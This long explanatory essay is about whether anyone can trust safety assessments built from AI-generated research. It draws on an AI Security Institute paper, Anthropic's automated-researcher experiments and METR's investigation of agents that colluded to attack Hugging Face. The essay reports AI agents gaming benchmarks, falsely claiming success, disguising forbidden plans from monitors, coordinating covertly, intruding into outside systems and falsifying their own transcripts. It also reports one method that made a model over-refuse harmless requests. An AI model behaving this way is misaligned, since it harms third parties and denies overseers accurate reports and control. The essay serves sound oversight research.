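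Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised a more practical objection in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, discuss it, simplify it and use it in other work, which tends to expose errors. They objected to proofs that computer programs are correct, which are so long and dull that they expected nobody would read them and thought nobody should believe them. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to a verifier and comes back hours later to a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED".

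For the Riemann proof, the social process consisted of people scrutinizing how the proof was checked instead of reading it. Buzzard and Ellenberg had questioned the formal statement years before anyone could prove it. Programmers had tried to break the kernels, repaired them and written new ones, and dozens of people compared the files they had compiled. This work helps with every later proof in Lean, whereas reading one proof carefully helps mainly with that proof.

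The more familiar kind of social process has also begun. Rubinstein used three companies' AI models to write a guide to the proof in the style of ordinary number theory. The second draft, from 22 November, is 265 pages long. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen numbered assumptions and proves none of them outright. A referee would reject it as a proof, but it is one of the first attempts to explain to mathematicians why the theorem is true.

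## Safety assessments built on research done by AI

Nobody knows how to state "this AI model is safe to deploy" as a theorem, whereas the Riemann hypothesis can be stated in twenty lines that a person can check. Assessors have to judge the safety claim from experiments, audits and arguments, and AI agents are starting to produce some of this evidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a May 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that evidence produced by agents could persuade careful reviewers and still be disastrously wrong, even if no agent was trying to mislead them.

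### A plan to automate the research

The paper examines a leading proposal for aligning very capable AI, in which each generation of agents helps to make the next one safe:

1. People build agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests. They confirm that these agents aren't scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden aim.
2. The agents and human researchers study how to align the next generation, which is somewhat more capable.
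3. They combine the results into an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next generation isn't scheming.
4. If the estimate is good enough, the company deploys the new agents, which then join the research on the generation after them.

People hand over more of the work to AI each time. The overall safety assessment could be a safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. It has to show that the risk is low, and its estimate of the risk has to be calibrated. If many assessments each put the risk of scheming at 1%, about one in 100 of the models assessed should be scheming.

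The plan could fail because a scheming agent sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next generation. In the second case, people would at least know they had failed. The paper sets both aside and focuses on undetected errors, which would leave people confident that a dangerous model was safe.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, has a clear test of success. A fuzzy task has no such test, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, most people can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even though they would struggle to define what makes it show one.

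The dangerous tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, although they had little evidence for it. Asking more physicists would not have helped, because they shared the mistake. They changed their minds only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

Alignment researchers can't count on a similar correction. The decisive test would be to put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see whether it does, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Judging how much the results reveal about the powerful model is a fuzzy task, and so is combining many results into one probability.

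At first, people would make most of these judgements, although agents would have to make some even in tasks that seem well defined. An agent that searches for bad behaviour, for example, has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous conversation. Later, agents would propose new lines of research and write the safety assessments themselves, perhaps using concepts that people don't know. The human researchers would then be like a funding body reviewing the research it paid for.

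### Five reasons why errors are harder to catch

Human research contains undetected errors too. The paper gives five reasons to expect errors in AI research to be harder to find:

- Optimisation pressure: training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that reviewers miss.
- Alien mistakes: an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it. A reviewer may not look for a mistake that a human researcher would be unlikely to make.
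- Correlated research: agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes.
- Research volume: agents can produce far more research than people, and an assessment may draw on much more evidence.
- Arguments that people can't evaluate: an agent's reasoning may depend on unfamiliar concepts, or on patterns learned from more data than anyone could study.

A larger volume of research contains more errors, and reviewers who have to hurry catch a smaller share of them. More reviewers would help with this, but a larger body of evidence also has more connections between its parts. Some of these appear only when a reader considers three or more papers together, and 1,000 papers contain about 166 million groups of three. For example, suppose someone flips two fair coins and writes down each result and whether they match. A reader who knows only one of these three facts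 can't infer either of the others, but a reader who knows any two can work out the third. Reviewers who each read their own share of the papers could easily miss a connection like this.

By contrast, a single argument that people can't evaluate is enough to create a competence gap if the safety assessment depends on it.

The two problems also make each other worse. A reviewer who has a hundred papers to read by Friday and gets stuck on one can't easily tell whether another day's work would be enough to understand it or whether nobody could follow it, and may take it on trust in either case. Volume also gives people a reason to let agents combine the evidence, which is how unfamiliar concepts would enter the assessment itself. If reviewers can't follow a paper, they also can't tell which other papers depend on the same assumption.

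The evidence that AI research already contains such errors is mixed. The paper cites tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. But people can catch many of these errors fairly easily. The paper predicts that the errors will become harder to catch as agents take on work that is harder to check.

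### Ten papers that share an assumption

Even if every paper is correct, an assessor can go wrong by combining them badly. The Institute's researchers imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. They give no figures, but suppose the assessor starts with even odds that the model is scheming, and each paper halves the odds.

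If the papers are independent, the odds fall by half ten times:

1/2^10 = 1/1,024, or a probability of about 0.1%

If all ten papers depend entirely on the shared assumption, they amount to one piece of evidence. The first paper halves the odds to 1 to 2, a probability of about 33%, and the other nine leave them unchanged. An assessor who treated the papers as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 340.

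Experts could read every paper correctly and still miss the mistake. Suppose ten experts read one paper each, and each correctly reports that the paper, taken alone, halves the odds. The error occurs when somebody multiplies the ten results together as if they were independent. To combine them correctly, the assessor also needs to know which of the papers would be wrong if a given one were.

One person who read all ten papers might notice an assumption that they all state. But papers can depend on each other in ways that don't appear in the text. The same model may have written all ten and chosen an unsuitable test each time, or the reviewers may share a bias. Papers can also become dependent later. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become invalid at the same time.

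In a less extreme case, the papers are independent if the assumption is right and worthless if it is wrong. Suppose the assessor, after reading all ten, is 90% sure of the assumption. The probability of scheming is then:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

With 1,000 papers instead of ten, the risk would still be about 5%, because nearly all of it comes from the assumption. Evidence that made the assessor 99% sure of the assumption would reduce the risk to about 0.6% with only the original ten papers. Producing more research of the same kind would therefore reduce the risk much less than testing the assumption the existing papers share.

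This is a serious problem for the view that assessors can manage a volume gap by sampling. None of the papers is faulty, so a random sample would turn up no faults, and the assessor would still be wrong about the risk. The strong form of the equivalence claim looks much more plausible for evidence that people have to combine than for tax returns, which they can judge one at a time.

### Ways to reduce the reading

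The simplest remedy is to have an agent pick out a few key papers, which people could then read closely for shared assumptions. But as the Institute's paper points out, the assessor would have to trust the agent's judgement of which papers matter. If the agent chose ten papers out of 10,000, the assessor could check those ten thoroughly and still not know whether the other 9,990 contradicted them.

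*Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests compressing the research instead, which it calls "compactification". Agents would periodically produce a few completely new pieces of research to capture what the whole collection had taught them. A separate agent would then see only the new pieces and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. More accurate predictions would earn a higher score, which developers could train agents to improve.

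This has an advantage over picking papers because a compression that left out an important result should make that result harder to predict. People would also have fewer pieces of evidence to combine. However, the score measures how well the new pieces match the old conclusions, not whether those conclusions are true. If 1,000 papers shared a mistake, a good compression would reproduce it. People might find the mistake more easily in five papers than in 1,000, but only if they could recognise it.

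Another approach is to break the assessment into smaller questions, as debate does. One question might be how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about the new one. Experts could still disagree about that, but decomposition would help if they judged it more reliably than the whole assessment. Putting the answers back together is harder, because a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on each other, whereas in most existing methods the conclusion follows logically from the smaller claims.

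Some specialists in safety cases use Bayesian belief networks for this, which are diagrams that show which claims depend on which others, with probabilities attached. In the ten-paper example, the shared assumption would appear once in the diagram, connected to all ten papers, so the calculation would no longer count it ten times. But the diagram can include only the connections that the people drawing it know about.

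Summarising in layers could cover much more material. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used this method to look for cheating in records of agents' work that were too long to read at once. An AI monitor divided each record into equal chunks, summarised each chunk and rated how suspicious it was. It then grouped the summaries and summarised each group, repeating this until one summary remained. If every layer shortened the text tenfold, four layers would achieve the 10,000-fold reduction in Lermen's estimate.

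Each layer can also lose details. If a crucial detail had a 90% chance of surviving each layer, it would have only a 66% chance of surviving all four. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping the highest suspicion rating from any chunk, so a single clear instance of cheating was enough to flag the whole record. That works for a fault that is visible in one place, but in the ten-paper example every chunk would get a low suspicion rating.

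### Anthropic's automated researchers

Chen and colleagues used these summaries in an experiment at Anthropic, published in August 2026, on whether AI agents could do alignment research themselves. The agents tried to correct ten known faults in AI models: sycophancy, hallucination, deception, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, concealing uncertainty, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), giving in to jailbreaks, and obeying instructions hidden in documents.

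A team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents shared their results and used them to choose what to try next.

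For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A perfect score is 1, so a model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have achieved half of the possible improvement. The program combined the shares by taking their geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product when there are three. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.4, compared with 0.57 for an ordinary average. If the score on any benchmark didn't improve, the combined score was zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

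The leading method for every fault also improved the model's score on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods the team chose for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced nearly every fault in open-ended conversations, in which another AI model tried to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

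The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The comparison still suggests that producing ideas may soon take very little work compared with deciding whether to rely on them.

An earlier experiment gave similar evidence. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine agents looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. They closed 97% of the gap between the teacher's performance and the best the strong model could do, while two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. But the agents' best method made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's normal training system. Anthropic concluded that evaluation,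 rather than ideas, could become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

Chen and colleagues also ran a small version of the plan that the Institute's paper examines. They had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the Opus model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten known faults, so even a perfect score wouldn't have ruled out scheming.

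### What people checked

The agents proposed 1,601 methods, far more than a person could inspect by rerunning them, according to Chen and colleagues. People and AI models therefore divided the checking.

| What needed checking | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|
| Whether each benchmark measured the right fault | People, who inspected about 25 questions and 25 answers from each |
| Whether the human researchers' ideas were sound | A second human expert |
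| Whether the agents' code followed the rules | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| How the trained models behaved in open-ended conversations | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Whether the agents had cheated | Claude Sonnet 5, then Claude Opus 4.8 |

The gap between the amount of output and what people could review was quite small here. One person spending 20 minutes on each paper could read all 1,601 short papers in about 13 weeks. But reading them would not show whether the methods worked or whether the agents had followed the rules, so it made sense for people to concentrate on the benchmarks.

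The Claude monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, an agent tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it. None of the 39 cases produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as a success. The true number may be higher because the agents were also Claude, and the monitors may have missed some kinds of cheating for the same reason that the agents tried them.

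The benchmarks were even more important than the monitors. When a team working on hidden instructions had only one benchmark to improve, its best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that benchmark. On two similar benchmarks that the team hadn't seen, the method achieved 2.0% on one and −11.9% on the other, where it made the model worse. A person who read the method and the first result might reasonably have concluded that the method worked.

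In another part of the experiment, agents tried to improve a larger model on ten safety measures at once. The highest-scoring method got 48 points, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The best method they accepted got 22. They had expected this problem and set a limit on refusals before the agents started. Without that limit, they would have chosen a much less useful model and believed it was the best.

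Their check on general ability was also fairly loose. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check allowed these falls because the test had too few questions to reliably detect falls smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

Anthropic also published a web version of the study under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. In that version, Chen, Wen and Kirchner wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". In the paper, they wrote that benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance determine whether a fix works. The paper's wording is more accurate because fallible humans chose the benchmarks.

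### Starting with research that experiments can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is more hopeful about automation, mainly because some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. Carlsmith distinguishes three ways of judging research. People can judge some research just by seeing whether a number went up, as with Anthropic's benchmarks. They judge what Carlsmith calls normal science by checking whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data, or by checking the mathematics. They can judge conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, only by thinking and arguing about it.

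People have a good record of judging normal science but a poor one of judging conceptual research. Carlsmith therefore proposes first automating the alignment research that experiments or formal methods can check, then using a great deal of that research to learn how to automate the conceptual part. For instance, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields reach the same results with the model's help. If a method of oversight worked well in many such tests, people would have more reason to trust it on questions whose answers nobody knows.

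Researchers could also study how an agent's reliability changes with difficulty. Suppose people can judge its work at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. Researchers could train it at level 1 and see whether it does equally good work at level 2. If it does, that is some evidence that it will also do good work at level 3. This is like trusting a textbook on string theory because of its authors' track record, without following the equations. The method fails if the agent is scheming, because it could behave well only where people can check its work.

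Another difficulty, according to the Institute's paper, is that people can't directly measure how well an agent does a task they can't judge, so they need a theory of when good work on one task carries over to another. For example, learning to predict the results of existing honesty tests very accurately may not help an agent design a better test if the existing ones don't measure honesty well.

Carlsmith's goal is more modest than overseeing a superintelligence, because the agents only have to match the best human researchers. Experts can presumably judge research at their own level, at least when the researcher isn't trying to deceive them. If so, the main difficulty in the first stage of the plan is the volume of research to review. The difficulty of assessing systems more competent than their assessors would come later, when these agents helped to align more capable systems.

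Carlsmith concedes that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of the risk. This step goes wrong in the ten-paper example. Carlsmith disagrees with the Institute's paper mostly about how much of this work people can do themselves, and is cautiously optimistic that building the first agents won't require major conceptual advances and that people could do much of the remaining conceptual work without much help from AI.

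### Why experiments need an argument behind them

The essay *Automation collapse* explains why experiments alone can't provide the assurance. Suppose an AI agent invents a new way to train safe models. People don't study how the method works, but they run tests they designed and see that the trained models behave well. Their confidence then depends entirely on the claim that these tests would have caught an unsafe model. That is a claim about a setup that people designed, made up of the agent, its environment and the tests.

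The arrangement is in effect a human-written safety method in which AI fills in the details, so it needs as thorough a safety case as any other human-written method. The "collapse" in the title is that people still have to make this argument, although the arrangement seemed to let AI take over the hard part of the work. A comment on the essay gives a more general reason. People can learn about a process by examining its design or observing its results, and either way they need an argument that what they have seen implies safety.

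For Chen and colleagues' experiment, the argument would have to show that a method which improves all the benchmarks and passes the audit makes a model safer. The failure with a single benchmark shows that we can't assume this. But people would have to make the argument only once, not 1,601 times. It wouldn't get longer with more methods, just as Lean's kernel doesn't get longer with longer proofs. However, Lean's rules guarantee that an accepted proof is correct, whereas a model can do well on every benchmark and still be unsafe.

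Alternatively, people could read the agents' explanations of why their methods work. That would avoid the collapse, but people would then have to judge novel arguments and experiments, possibly in large numbers, which would bring back both the volume gap and the competence gap.

*Automation collapse* recommends writing the safety case before the automated research begins, and asking whether a simpler arrangement would do. For example, a developer might plan to have an agent search freely for situations in which a model misbehaves. If there is good reason to expect the agent to find them, a narrower model, trained only to rewrite conversations until the tested model misbehaves, might find them too. Assessors would then have fewer possible actions to analyse, and the developer might be able to use a weaker model, which would be less likely to be dangerous itself.

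## METR's investigation of about 1,200 AI agents

Assessors sometimes have to work out what AI agents have already done, mainly from records of each agent's actions and reasoning. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but many found a way to exchange messages and planned the attack together.

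OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate. Two of the three investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. The copy had 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, but about 63,000 were separate messages. Most transcripts were many millions of tokens long.

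The team worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. In that time, three people reading 250 words a minute for ten hours a day could read 2.7 million words, which is perhaps one transcript. If the average transcript had only two million words, one person would need about 90 years of full-time work to read them all. Reading only the messages, at ten seconds each, would have taken 175 of the 180 hours the three people had. Ten seconds would often have been too short, because the agents wrote in a dense shorthand that made little sense without context.

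The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading:

1. The model went through every transcript looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. It listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.
2. An AI agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, and looked up the context of some of them.
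3. The agent wrote a report with its conclusions and the best examples.
4. The investigators read some of these reports and checked what they could against the transcripts.

The investigators ran twelve searches like this on the full set of transcripts. The whole investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators read many messages and parts of many transcripts themselves, but an AI agent had usually picked out those parts.

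The AI agents that did the reading produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis. This was less than the original material, but for three of the twelve searches the investigators still didn't have time to read and use much of it.

### Checking for missing transcripts

Sampling worked well for checking whether the investigators had all the relevant transcripts. OpenAI first gave them about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. To test this set, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and had an AI agent look for the transcript in which each was written. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the agent could find who wrote only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then ran a larger test and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity.

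OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set of transcripts, and the investigators repeated the test. The AI agent identified the likely author of 99 messages out of 100, so the investigators could be 95% confident that the set included transcripts from the agents behind at least 95% of the messages. Many transcripts had gaps, so METR estimated that the set covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

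This test needed only a small sample because each message either appeared in a transcript or didn't. Finding a match among billions of tokens took a long search, but a person could confirm most matches quickly. The test couldn't detect agents that had communicated only through other channels, though METR's other searches suggested that little of the relevant communication went through them.

### Counts and motives

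METR's findings differed in how much judgement they required and how firmly the investigators could support them.

| Finding | How METR reached it | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the message board | Text search, with a check on 100 messages | A few agents may be missing |
| About 700 joined the attack | A model read every transcript | Depends on what counts as joining |
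| Most wanted to learn how the benchmark scored them | A model labelled the reasoning of 100 agents | Nobody inspected the labels carefully |
| At least 96 agents falsified part of their transcript | A model read every transcript | The search missed some known cases |
| Agents rarely thought about deceiving people | A model read every transcript | Stronger examples may exist |

OpenAI counted the agents on the board by searching the transcripts for the board's name, which gave 1,196 matches. This required almost no judgement, since anyone who repeated the search on the same files would get the same number. Counting the agents that joined the attack took more judgement because it required a rule about what joining meant. METR included preparation in its search, such as looking online for leaked passwords and keys, so a stricter rule would probably give a figure below 700.

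Identifying the agents' motives required much more judgement. METR took 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour and had AI agents label the reasons given in their reasoning. The AI agents labelled 97 as interested in how the benchmark scored them and 89 as interested in finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts, so most had both motives. An AI agent also chose a main motive for each, picking scoring for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30.

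METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand the scoring, rather than to steal answers. If the AI agent that did the labelling had mislabelled 15 of the 60, however, the two motives would have been equally common. METR said it was often unclear which motive an agent had, since it might want another agent's records for either reason. But in OpenAI's account, which The Decoder had summarised earlier, the agents broke in to steal solutions.

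Labelling all 700 agents would reduce the sampling error, but it wouldn't make ambiguous passages clearer. Researchers might learn more by telling new copies of the agents exactly how the scoring worked, putting them in a simulated version of the situation, and seeing whether they still attacked. METR couldn't try this because OpenAI had deactivated the model that ran about 95% of the agents involved.

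### What a transcript search can miss

A keyword search misses anything an agent phrased differently. Newer tools use language models to search by meaning. In Docent, a tool from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, a user describes a behaviour in ordinary language and a model looks for matching passages in a set of transcripts. METR's searches with GPT-5.6 Sol worked much the same way.

People can find a search's false alarms by reading its results. For example, METR searched for agents that had considered alerting a person to the cheating or the attack. The search returned ten results, of which between three and six were real, and none of those agents had alerted anyone. Finding what a search missed is harder, because the missed cases are in transcripts that nobody has read.

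METR learned by accident that its searches had missed some cases of deception. Some agents had falsified their transcripts so that the record of an action didn't match what the agent had done. An early search for deception didn't catch this. A later search designed to find it identified 96 transcripts but missed several cases the investigators already knew about, including one by the agent that had started the message board. METR thought the model doing the search had trouble following these complicated manipulations. It expected the true number to be somewhat higher than 96 but didn't estimate by how much.

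Known cases can provide such an estimate. Suppose the investigators had found 20 falsified transcripts by other means, and the search had caught 16 of them. That would suggest a recall of 80% and a true total of about 120. This estimate would be too low if the known cases were unusually easy to find. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but a successful large one might leave no trace in the transcript.

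The results also depended on how METR defined the behaviour. A strict search found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while looser criteria gave about 50%.

Missed cases matter most when the finding is that something didn't happen. If three agents had tried to alert a person, and the search had an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt, it would miss all three one time in eight. METR's conclusion that agents rarely thought about deceiving people is also vulnerable to missed cases.

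The investigators believed a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI agents' mistakes. By that standard, their problem was the volume of material to review, and they dealt with it by using readers with worse judgement than their own. One AI agent left a lot of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

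The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent-looking description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's account didn't make the deception clear. When the investigators asked a second AI agent to review the case, it said that the first account might have made the behaviour sound too concerning.

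GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, which makes correlated errors a particular worry. METR had previously found that the model cheated more than any other publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The investigators didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. A model from another company might have been less likely to share its blind spots.

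### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Some limits on the investigation were unrelated to the number of transcripts or how hard they were to understand. OpenAI set the period under investigation, which left out the agents' use of message boards in training since May and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreement covered seven questions, which did not include whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

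Lack of access is a third obstacle to assurance, separate from volume and difficulty. It arises when assessors could read and understand the evidence but whoever holds it won't let them see it. More reviewers or better-qualified ones wouldn't help. Limited access can also make the volume problem worse. OpenAI planned to give the investigators two days, and even with six they had to leave much of the AI agents' work unchecked.

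The obstacle can affect some assessors and not others. METR's investigators saw the transcripts, but readers of their report can't, so they can't relabel the 100 agents' motives. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also admitted that concern about companies no longer inviting outsiders to investigate had affected its judgement during editing, though it stood by its findings.

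Access was a bigger problem for readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

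METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason to withhold the evidence, but readers can't check it, however short it is.

METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR's account of it. A second evaluator with the same access could test that account. Publishing all the evidence might not settle the matter, because much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to weigh it.

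A report can also depend on secret evidence without containing any visible redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, although Anthropic hadn't asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. The public could read only summaries of the results.

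Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this sentence with the private version that METR saw, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

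In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public version lacked a sentence that readers could have understood in a few seconds and that would have told them how close Anthropic thought it was to a factor of two.
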